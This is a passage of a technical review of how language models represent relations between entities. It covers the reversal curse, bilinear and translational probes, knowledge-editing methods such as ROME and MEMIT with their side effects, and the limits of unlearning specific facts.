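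Marie as subject: (0, 2, 2, 0)  
Pierre as subject: (0, 0, 0, 2)  
"is married to": (2, 2, 0, 0)

After "Marie is married to", the logits are (2, 4, 2, 0) and the model answers "Pierre". After "Pierre is married to", they are (2, 2, 0, 2), so the correct answer, Marie, ties with Pierre and Paris. The model got both questions right when Pierre's subject vector was (2, 0, 0, 2). But training on "Marie is married to Pierre" doesn't teach it that vector, because Pierre is the answer in that sentence, not the subject.

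Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that this can happen even when the inverse relation has the vector TransE would give it. They study a one-layer transformer that adds the subject and relation vectors and multiplies the sum by a matrix, with the vector for "wife" set to the negative of the vector for "husband". After training only on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model, when asked for Bob's wife, gives Alice the same score as every other wife. One block of the matrix maps wives to husbands and another maps husbands to wives, and training on these facts stores information about particular couples only in the first block.

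### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. In one set of 30 facts, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another set of 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set stated its facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered newly worded questions.

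| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Training on a fact didn't make the reverse answer more likely. After a description, all four sizes of GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. A larger dataset didn't help. However, GPT-4 answered the reverse question correctly when the fact was in its prompt. Models can therefore make the inference, but they don't seem to make it while learning a fact from training text.

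To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. Given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

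Which person is famous may matter more than the direction of the relation. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) ranked lists of 64 candidate names using sentences that led either from child to parent or from parent to child. The child-to-parent sentences did 11.8 points better on the paper's main set of facts, but 6.9 points worse when the parent was the famous one. Both figures average the results for questions about parents and questions about children.

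### Results for newer models

The best models of 2025 had a fairly small gap between direct and reverse questions about real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* called a question direct if its answer came second in the original Wikipedia text, and reverse if it came first. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, but none did clearly worse on them in multiple-choice form.

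The questions were too different from those about celebrities' parents to measure progress since GPT-4. These models have also probably seen many of the facts in both orders, so a small gap doesn't show that they can learn a fact in one order and use it in the other. Invented facts are a better test, and the reversal curse persists on them, at least in small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found accuracy near 0% in the reverse direction after ordinary training on four datasets, three of which they tested with Gemma 3 4B.

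### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree on whether the reverse fact is missing from the model or just hard to recall.

| Explanation | Cause of the failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional training | "A is B" trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B | Add reversed text |
| Retrieval | The model has learned the link but can't recall it from B | Write training documents in the order in which the model recalls facts |
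| Factorisation | The model learns only one way of dividing a text into context and prediction | Train it to predict any part of the text from any other |

The first explanation is that a language model learns to predict each token only from the tokens before it, so training on "A is B" reinforces only the prediction of B after A (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Berglund and colleagues suggest that such an update may add information about B to the representation of A, but not the other way round. This fits subject enrichment, which happens at whichever entity comes first.

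The training method affects how well a model answers reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on these questions for GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

The most direct remedy is to train on text in the missing order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained a model on every text both forwards and backwards, without reversing chosen strings such as names. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

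Ma and colleagues instead added training sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly matched couples, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. The model was never trained on "The wife of Bob is Alice", but it was trained to give Alice as the answer to a question about a wife. The method is fragile, with accuracy of nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" was enough in their proof but never worked in the real model.

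### Is the fact missing or hard to recall?

The main evidence for the retrieval explanation comes from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned chat models on the same kind of invented facts and added multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response.

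| Order in training | Given in the question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

After name-first training, the model almost never produced the name from the description, yet it usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that it has learned the link but recalls it poorly in reverse. However, one-directional storage can also explain this result. Given four names, the model can recall each person's description and choose the name that matches. This requires only the direction it was trained on. The multiple-choice results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also allow both explanations. Extended reasoning could help similarly, if the model generates candidate names and checks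 each one.

The last row of the table is harder to explain by storage alone. The model could produce the name from the description in 86.1% of open questions, but did little better than guessing when it had to choose the name from four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they asked four models to write a relevant fact before choosing, the fact had a name as its subject in at least 70% of cases in every test.

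Lin and colleagues could not remove this tendency with more training. Extending training from 3 to 20 epochs (passes through the data) left multiple-choice accuracy near chance, and practice questions helped only with the people they covered. The researchers therefore suggest rewriting training documents to put names first. This should help with multiple choice, but the second row of the table shows that models would still fail open reverse questions.

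### The factorisation account

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat one-directional training as a case of a more general problem. The probability of two tokens A and B together can be divided in two ways:

p(A) · p(B given A) = p(B) · p(A given B)

Ordinary training fits the left-hand side. The right-hand side should have the same value, but the model calculates "A given B" in a separate run, and nothing in its training ensures that the two sides are equal.

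This account also implies that some remedies should fail. Reversing a text token by token turns "Uriah Hawthorne" into "Hawthorne Uriah", so the model still isn't trained to write the name in its normal order from the description. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens and training the model to predict them from the rest can also fail, because a long name may never be hidden all at once. Kitouni and colleagues therefore hid a share that varied randomly from none to all of the text. They tested these methods on pairs of artificial token sequences.

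| Training method | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Hiding a fixed share | 21% | 22% |
| Hiding a random share | 100% | 100% |

The gains were smaller on more realistic data. For 10,000 invented biographies, hiding a random share of the text raised accuracy from 0% to 68% when the model had to name a person from their birth date. On Wikipedia passages, it raised backward accuracy only from 4.3% to 7.9% and lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%.

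A remedy also shouldn't make every relation symmetric, since Alice can like Bob without Bob liking Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities, where a model that confuses the two directions can pick the wrong neighbour. A model trained on copies with the entities in reverse order made this error 44% of the time. Adding a marker to the reversed copies eliminated the error, as did hiding a random share of the tokens during training.

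Even when masking works, it may do so by teaching the reverse fact separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the first entity. When training does hide it, the model has to predict the first entity from the second, which is the same as the reverse question except for word order. The trained models' states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't separate fact-reverse differences from some other differences between facts. In the masked version of Gemma, it couldn't even separate them from differences between unrelated facts. These results showed no sign of a fixed vector meaning "reverse this fact", though a non-linear rule could exist.

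### Families with missing parents

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer could learn a general rule for reversing relations. They trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members, linked by 36 facts that used the relations husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. A typical training sentence was "Jamie Scott Wall husband Jacob Scott Wall".

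For 500 families, the training text included every fact. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which became the test. For example, the model had to name Dalton's father after training on the facts that Jacob's son is Dalton, Jamie's son is Dalton, and Jamie's husband is Jacob. Reversing the "son" facts gives both parents, and the "husband" fact shows that Jacob is the father.

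Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, using three random seeds for each of nine weight decay values from 0 to 6. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training and so discourages memorisation. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing parents. At higher values, some models got nearly all of them right while others still failed. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, accuracy on reversed questions also varied with weight decay, from 12% at 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

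This test is easier than the one with invented celebrities because the training text contains thousands of examples of parent facts alongside their inverses. Each document also lists all of one family's facts in random order, so the model is sometimes trained to predict parents' names from text about their children. These advantages weren't sufficient, though, since the models with little weight decay were trained on the same text.

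### Three probes for the relation

Kim and colleagues then compared the hidden states of models that scored over 98% on the missing parents with those of models that scored under 40%, to find the form of the relation. In the table, s and o are the hidden states at the last token of the subject's and object's names, at the same layer.

| Probe | Assumption | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ws + b is close to the final state before the answer | An LRE, from ten examples per relation |
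| Translational | s + v is close to o | v is the average of o − s |
| Bilinear | sᵀMo is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones | M fitted by regression to 1,250 people |

The probes were tested on 125 families that weren't used to fit them. A probe can get a third of the answers right without using the subject's first name. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, and each family has three husbands, so a probe that identifies the family and the relation has only three candidates.

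In the successful models, the bilinear probe rose above 95% in the middle layers and did best in layers 6 to 9 of 12. The linear and translational probes averaged near or below one third. No probe did well on average in the models that failed on the missing parents, although a few of those models had good linear maps for particular relations.

The bilinear probe is much more flexible than the translational one, with about 800,000 parameters per relation instead of 896. But flexibility alone doesn't explain its success, because it had to work on new families and it failed on the other models. The bilinear probe also had far more examples than the linear probe, though giving the linear probe 500 examples didn't improve it.

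### Husband and wife are inverses

The translational probe worked only for the husband and wife relations, and only in the successful models. These relations are inverses of each other. If Jamie's husband is Jacob, then Jacob's wife is Jamie. Both relations are also one-to-one in this dataset, so translation can represent them with v and −v. Kim and colleagues describe them as symmetric, which would contradict the proof that a symmetric relation needs a zero vector, but symmetry would require Jacob's husband to be Jamie. The dataset contains no truly symmetric relation, such as "spouse" or "sibling".

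The theory also predicts translation's failure for parent and child relations, since siblings share a father and a married couple share a son. It doesn't explain the failure for "brother" and "sister". Every sibling pair in the sample families is one brother and one sister, so these relations are also one-to-one inverses and suit translation, even though the model didn't learn them that way.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the matrices obey the rules that RESCAL, the bilinear method for knowledge graphs, would suggest. The transpose of the husband matrix identified wives, and the transpose of the brother matrix identified sisters. This adds little to the probe results, however. Let X be a table with a 1 for each true husband pair and a 0 elsewhere. The table for wives is Xᵀ, and regression on Xᵀ gives exactly the transpose of the matrix for X, whatever the hidden states are. (The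 match is only approximate if the two regressions use different amounts of regularisation.)

The composition test is more informative, because accurate pair scores don't guarantee that products of matrices will work. In the successful models, multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave a matrix that identified fathers with high accuracy. Similar products worked for mothers, sons and daughters. All the products worked best in the same middle layers as the bilinear probe.

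### Changing one marriage

If a model has a single structure for related facts, changing one fact might also change the others. Kim and colleagues made 50 separate edits to each model, replacing a woman's husband with another member of the same family each time. They fine-tuned only the output weights of one feed-forward network, and repeated each edit at all 12 layers. They then checked three kinds of related facts: the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children.

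Nearly all the edits changed the target fact as intended. They often spread to related facts in models with the bilinear structure, but almost never in the others. Models with this structure also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy predicted how far edits spread, with an R² of 0.939 (1 would be a perfect fit).

Edits made in layers 1 to 4 spread best. These layers come before those where the bilinear probe was most accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change the representation while the model is still building it.

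The R² of 0.939 is less conclusive than it looks. If most models either learn the structure well or hardly at all, the difference between these two groups alone could produce a close fit. Nobody tested whether removing the bilinear structure from a working model stops edits from spreading. Weight decay might cause both the structure and the spread. Editing a mother's husband changes her children's father only because the two are always the same person in this dataset. If a real mother remarried, a model that changed her children's father would be wrong.

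### Evidence from pretrained models

Kim and colleagues didn't test large pretrained models, which they expect to represent different kinds of knowledge in different ways. The closest evidence so far is in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, where Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) applied a bilinear probe to relations between word meanings in several kinds of pretrained model. They tested two symmetric relations (synonyms and antonyms) and four asymmetric ones, such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of".

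The hidden states reflected the properties of the asymmetric relations only moderately well, and those of the symmetric ones less well. The bilinear form can represent symmetric relations, so it doesn't explain the weaker result. Adding a function vector inside GPT-J also works fairly well for antonyms, so a model can use a symmetric relation that is hard to find in the geometry of its word representations. Cao and colleagues studied word meanings, not facts about particular people or places, so their results don't show whether a bilinear structure helps a large model reverse a fact.

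## What this means for editing facts

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model by altering the model's weights. This would be hard to do without changing other facts if the model only added a subject vector to a relation vector. Suppose Ana was born in Paris and works there, and we want to change her workplace to London. Changing her subject vector to favour London would weaken Paris as her birthplace by the same amount, and changing the vector for "works in" would affect everyone's workplace.

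A transformer can do more than add vectors, but the best-known editing method writes the new fact into the subject's hidden state, so it might have similar side effects on the subject's other facts.

### How ROME edits one fact

After their work on restoring hidden states, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A feed-forward network turns a hidden state into a longer vector k, then multiplies k by a matrix W to get its output v. ROME treats W as an associative memory that returns the value v for the key k.

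Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location in the model from Seattle to Paris. To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the name "Space Needle", and averages the vectors k at the name's last token. This average is k\*.

ROME finds the value, v\*, by keeping the weights fixed and optimising the output at that token to make "Paris" as likely as possible after the prompt. A second term in the loss penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

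Finally, ROME changes W so that k\* returns exactly v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ  
Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that records how keys typically vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

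(Ŵ − W)k = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) · (v\* − Wk\*)

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with k\*. If C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), the output for the key (0, 1) stays the same, while the output for (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. The edit therefore affects other text only when its keys overlap with k\*, and it always changes the output along the same line.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts to insert. An edit succeeded if it made the new object more probable than the old one. Over 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the success rate was 100% on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that shared the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded 100% of the time on the original prompt, but it lowered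 the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

ROME worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had also found that restoring hidden states had a large effect. This match holds on average, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where tracing locates an individual fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the layer it changes.

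An extension called MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads each change over several middle layers. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the required change, the next a quarter of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about equally. If the columns of K are the subjects' keys and the columns of R are the changes wanted at one layer, that layer's update is

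ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This balances the new facts against the old ones instead of forcing an exact fit. Editing two relations together worked about as well as editing each separately did on average, even when their subjects and objects were of different types.

### The same fact asked from the object

If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, the model should now answer "What is the capital of England?" with "Paris". But the question doesn't mention Paris, so the model never computes the edited key. Meng and colleagues therefore describe ROME's edits as directional and say that changing both directions takes two edits.

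Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured this using relations whose reverse question has a single answer. They kept only edits where the model originally gave the old answer to the reverse question, so every method started with a score of zero. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3 8B.

| Method | Where it puts the new fact | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
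|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Existing weights | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | Existing weights | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | Existing weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | Added memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | The prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The results for the newer Qwen-3 8B were similar, with 0.3% for ROME and 48.2% for IKE on open reverse questions. Most methods also left the probability of the old reverse answer almost unchanged, as we would expect if reverse questions never trigger the edit.

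ROME did much better on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because a question like "Is the capital of England Paris?" does contain the edited subject. But the right answer was always "yes", so an edit that merely made the model more likely to answer "yes" would also have scored well.

The subject key can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning has no such key and fails just as badly. Fine-tuning has the same reversal curse as ordinary training. IKE avoids much of the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples, so the model can use the fact in either direction. But about half of its reverse answers were still wrong, and most of the wrong ones gave the old answer. Adding examples to the prompt also helped models already edited with ROME or MEMIT, but those models still did worse than IKE alone.

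*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how a model is trained from how it is edited. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, so they can in principle predict either entity in a fact from the other. But an edit fitted to one key can still fail to change the model's answer to the reverse question. The paper's remedy is to install keys from both sides of the statement, much like making two ROME edits.

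### Other facts about the subject

ROME computes its key from the subject's name in random contexts, so the key contains nothing about the relation being edited. In "Lionel Messi plays for the club called", the hidden state at "Messi" can't depend on the words after it. The edited feed-forward network therefore outputs roughly the same new value at that token whether the prompt is about Messi's language or his club.

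This needn't cause damage, because the new value could have a form that later layers use only for the right question, like the separate codes in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction. But ROME's loss doesn't require such a form. Its only protection for the other relations is the prompt "Messi is a", and some attention heads extract attributes other than the one requested.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, used ROME to change Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then output Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. To see how common such errors are, they checked whether the right answers to unrelated questions about the subject stayed more probable than the edit's new object.

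Another method, RETS, edits a later layer at the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state can depend on both the subject and the relation. It includes a constraint that protects other subjects. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Paraphrases of the edited fact | Same relation, similar subjects | Same subject, unrelated relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
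| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |

After a ROME edit, the new object ranked above the right answer in 58.9% of the unrelated questions. RETS, which edits at the end of the prompt, reduced this problem but caused some errors about other subjects. Without its subject constraint, the result is close to what pure addition predicts, which is that changing the relation vector affects every subject. RETS also generalised less well to paraphrases, and its fluency score fell from 626.8 to 577.4.

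ROME can also lose an edit when it makes a second one to the same subject. It would use almost the same key for Messi's language and his club, and the memory can return only one value per key. The first edit survives only to the extent that the second value preserves it, which the loss doesn't require. CounterFact hardly tests this because it averages 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) introduces a benchmark that averages 4.9.

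Edits can also disturb other subjects with overlapping keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), Kento Nishi and colleagues study how edits affect the geometry of related entities. Kim and colleagues summarise the results as showing that editing can break the structure in which the model has arranged its knowledge, and that this disruption correlates with reasoning failures. ROME's formula shifts entities with overlapping keys by different amounts, which changes their positions relative to one another and could explain the disruption.

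### Editing from the relation's side

An edit can also target the relation in a fact instead of the object. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether, for example, a model edited to complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city" also names Manila as Lyon's twin city.

After edits with ROME in GPT-2 XL, the new relation beat its competitor 99.99% of the time, but when the prompt asked for the object, the new object beat the old one only 27.9% of the time. The unedited model already preferred the new object 22.2% of the time on Meng and colleagues' CounterFact sample, so the edits had little effect on which object the model preferred.

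Editing the object seemed to carry over much better, with 96.1% success on relation prompts, but that score is weak evidence that the edit carried over. The new relation led by an average of only 0.17 percentage points, compared with 97.9 points for the new object on its own prompt. One method that mostly failed to change the object still scored 83.4% on the relation prompts.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* that models store entities and relations separately. They also found that attention and later feed-forward layers mattered more when they traced the relation tokens instead of the subject tokens. I think the editing results have a simpler explanation, which is that training a model to output "twin city" doesn't directly train it to output "Manila". *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) adapts ROME to use the relation as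 the key, but the algebra suggests a similar difficulty, because an edit whose key contained only the relation would affect every subject.

### Relations with several answers

The Roman Empire extended into both Europe and Asia. Suppose someone wants to replace Europe with Africa but keep Asia. ROME's loss decreases as "Africa" becomes more probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, pushing Africa towards 100% pushes Asia towards zero. The output layer could give both continents a high probability, but the loss is based only on Africa's.

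In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested edits on questions with at least three answers. Across 10,000 cases in GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded 75.3% of the time and MEMIT 61.1%. Both did worse as the number of answers increased. SetKE, which edits the answers as a set, reached 95.9%. It matches the desired answers to the model's predictions, choosing the pairing with the highest total probability, then trains on those pairs.

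The target also mattered for the older methods. In GPT-J, joining the new answers into one string raised ROME's success from 80.5% to 85.9% and MEMIT's from 67.5% to 82.3%. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from training on one answer at a time. But these scores measure whether the new answers replaced the old ones, not how often an edit to Europe would also remove Asia.

Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, came closer to testing this by adding an answer to an existing list, such as a new product to those of Apple. They measured how many of the original answers fell below the most probable wrong answer (RFF, weighted towards the more probable answers) and the ratio of the original answers' average probability after the edit to that before (CPC). They combined these into a forgetting score:

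AFF = 1 − (1 − RFF) · min(1, CPC)

Current editing methods inserted the new answer well, but they seriously disrupted the original answers and made wrong answers more likely. Adding loss terms that protect the original answers and suppress the wrong ones reduced the damage for four editing methods, which again suggests that the damage comes from the loss.

However, the forgetting score is somewhat too strict. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to each of two correct answers, and a perfect edit adds a third so that all three get 33%. Neither original answer falls below a wrong one, but CPC is 2/3, so the forgetting score is 1/3.

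Most editing benchmarks barely cover such relations. Wei and colleagues found that only 315 of 10,000 CounterFact facts share both subject and relation with another fact, and that none of 10,000 facts from zsRE, another standard test, do. A recent evaluation, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), leaves out relations such as "has child" because a changed answer might still be correct. This makes scoring more reliable but excludes the cases where an edit might replace a whole set of answers.

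### Facts that should change too

Most of the failures so far have involved unwanted changes, but many edits should also change other facts. If Messi moves to another team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects and test them with the RippleEdits benchmark, which includes both real changes that were recent at the time and invented ones.

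The table gives average accuracy for GPT-2 XL, counting only edits that worked and questions for which the model knew the necessary facts before the edit. MEND trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into more targeted edits.

| Test | Example, after giving the musician Prince a new sibling | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
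| Two steps, from the edited subject | The professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Two steps, to the edited subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

ROME's 37.6% on unrelated facts is close to the 41.1% that Liu and colleagues found with a different test. The question about Paisley Park Records shows another limit of a subject key. The prompt doesn't name Prince, so the edit can help only if the model identifies him as the founder before the edited layer and produces a key similar to the one for his name.

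ROME did better in larger models, but putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" worked even better. Averaged over the tests, prompting beat ROME by more than 10 points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

Models were less accurate on the logical consequences of an edit when the edited fact was about a popular subject. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy fell from 53.8% for a random sample of facts to 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that editing a fact about a well-known entity requires changing more related facts.

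RippleEdits also tests whether existing answers survive when an edit adds another, but on average it has only about one such question for every two edits. Each question asks for an answer other than the new one and accepts any of the original answers, so an edit could pass even if it removed all but one of them.

### One sentence doesn't settle the consequences

It isn't always clear what else an edit should change. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. They present this as successful generalisation because the text describes a medical researcher. But a person can work in medicine without inventing a vaccine, so this is also an unrequested false claim.

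Cohen and colleagues' rules have a similar problem. In one example, adding a sibling for Prince should leave his mother unchanged. But under another rule in the same paper, a person has the same mother as their sibling, which would give Prince his new sibling's mother. The edit doesn't specify whether the sibling gets Prince's mother, Prince gets the sibling's, or they are half-siblings.

*Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, the question of how a rational thinker should change other beliefs after accepting a new one. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper finds that this question has no simple solution and that current editing methods often fail to produce coherent updates.

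The same ambiguity makes some recorded errors look less serious. When LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt, 71% of its failures in a sample from RippleEdits were answers such as "unknown". This may be a reasonable response when an invented fact has made the correct answer unclear. After ROME edits, 45% of failures were answers of this kind, and another 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant answers, which are harder to excuse.

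*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. This could make the intended consequences explicit, but someone still has to choose the rules, and rules can have exceptions. For example, "siblings have the same mother" works for most families but fails for half-siblings who have different mothers.

### How much depends on the form of the relation?

Little of this evidence suggests that the form of a relation prevents editing. Hernandez and colleagues' linear edits worked far better for capitals than for CEOs, but ROME, which searches for a value using the full model and doesn't need a linear map, succeeded on nearly every CounterFact prompt. The main difficulty is changing the answers that depend on the edited fact without changing others.

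The reverse-direction results are the clearest evidence that the problem isn't the model's ability to handle relations. LLaMA-3 answered 51.8% of reverse questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, but almost none after a weight edit. This suggests that the model can often use the inverse relation, but the edit doesn't make the new fact available for reverse questions. How much unrelated facts shift depends heavily on where a method edits the model, and how many other correct answers disappear depends on what the method's loss function rewards, so better editing methods could reduce both problems.

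The form of the relation may matter more for spreading an edit to its consequences. Kim and colleagues' results on bilinear structure suggest this but don't establish the cause. Researchers could test it in large pretrained models by applying the same editing method to relations that affine maps fit well and relations they fit poorly, choosing relations whose facts are about equally common in the training data. If edits to CEOs spread as well as edits to capitals, the form of the relation probably isn't the main obstacle.

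## What this means for removing facts

Unlearning removes chosen information from a trained model. People want it mainly for private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, but unlearning has no new answer to check for. A model that no longer names Ana's mother may have lost the fact or only one way of expressing it.

### What counts as removal

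The target for removal can be a single triple, such as (Ana, mother, Eva). It can also be every fact the model stores about Ana, or a whole kind of fact, such as who anyone's mother is. Only the second of these should remove Ana's birthplace.

For any of these targets, a model can stop outputting a fact while still encoding it. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) distinguishes between removing information from the weights and preventing the model from outputting it without changing the weights. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal, because the change may affect only the last steps before the answer. With the attribute lens, for example, Hernandez and colleagues could often read the true answer from a hidden state when the model output a false one.

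*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) classifies forgetting by whether further training can reverse it and whether it damages other knowledge. Irreversible forgetting without such damage is ideal but remains hard to achieve.

Researchers often judge removal against a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to meet this standard exactly by recording a training run and replaying it without the deleted examples. With a random 5% of the data deleted, the replay reproduced all 2.8 billion parameters of a Pythia model exactly. The method works only if the developer set up the recording before training.

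However, deleting a document doesn't always delete the facts in it. Suppose we retrain a model without the sentence "Ana's mother is Eva", but other documents mention that Ana's brother is Leo and that Leo's mother is Eva. If the model works out who Ana's mother is from these facts, it meets the retraining standard but fails the stricter aim that nobody can learn this from the model. Most of the tests below use the stricter aim.

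### Four other routes to Ana's mother

Suppose that unlearning stops a model from completing "Ana's mother is" with "Eva". The fact may still be available in other ways.

| Route | Example | Why it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse question | "Eva's daughter is" | The answer depends on Eva's hidden state and Ana's unembedding vector, which unlearning may leave alone |
| Deduction | Ana's brother is Leo, and Leo's mother is Eva | The model can store these facts separately from the removed one |
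| Related question | "Ana's parents are" | Several relations can read the same property of a subject |
| Hidden state | The state at "Ana" still contains information about Eva | Subject enrichment happens before the model extracts an answer |

The reverse question is a problem only if the model has learned the fact in that direction. Because of the reversal curse, a model trained only on "Ana's mother is Eva" probably can't name Ana when asked who Eva's child is. If the training text contains both orders, the results of Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the model may store them separately, so removing one may not remove the other.

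Christ and colleagues found interchangeable maps, so related questions matter when removing a fact. If a model has a general way to read a subject's country, blocking one question about the country may leave the model able to answer others.

Hidden states may matter less when removing facts about a person's mother than when removing facts about their nationality or sport, because affine maps rarely recover the mother from them. But a more flexible method might still find her name there.

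### Deducing a removed fact

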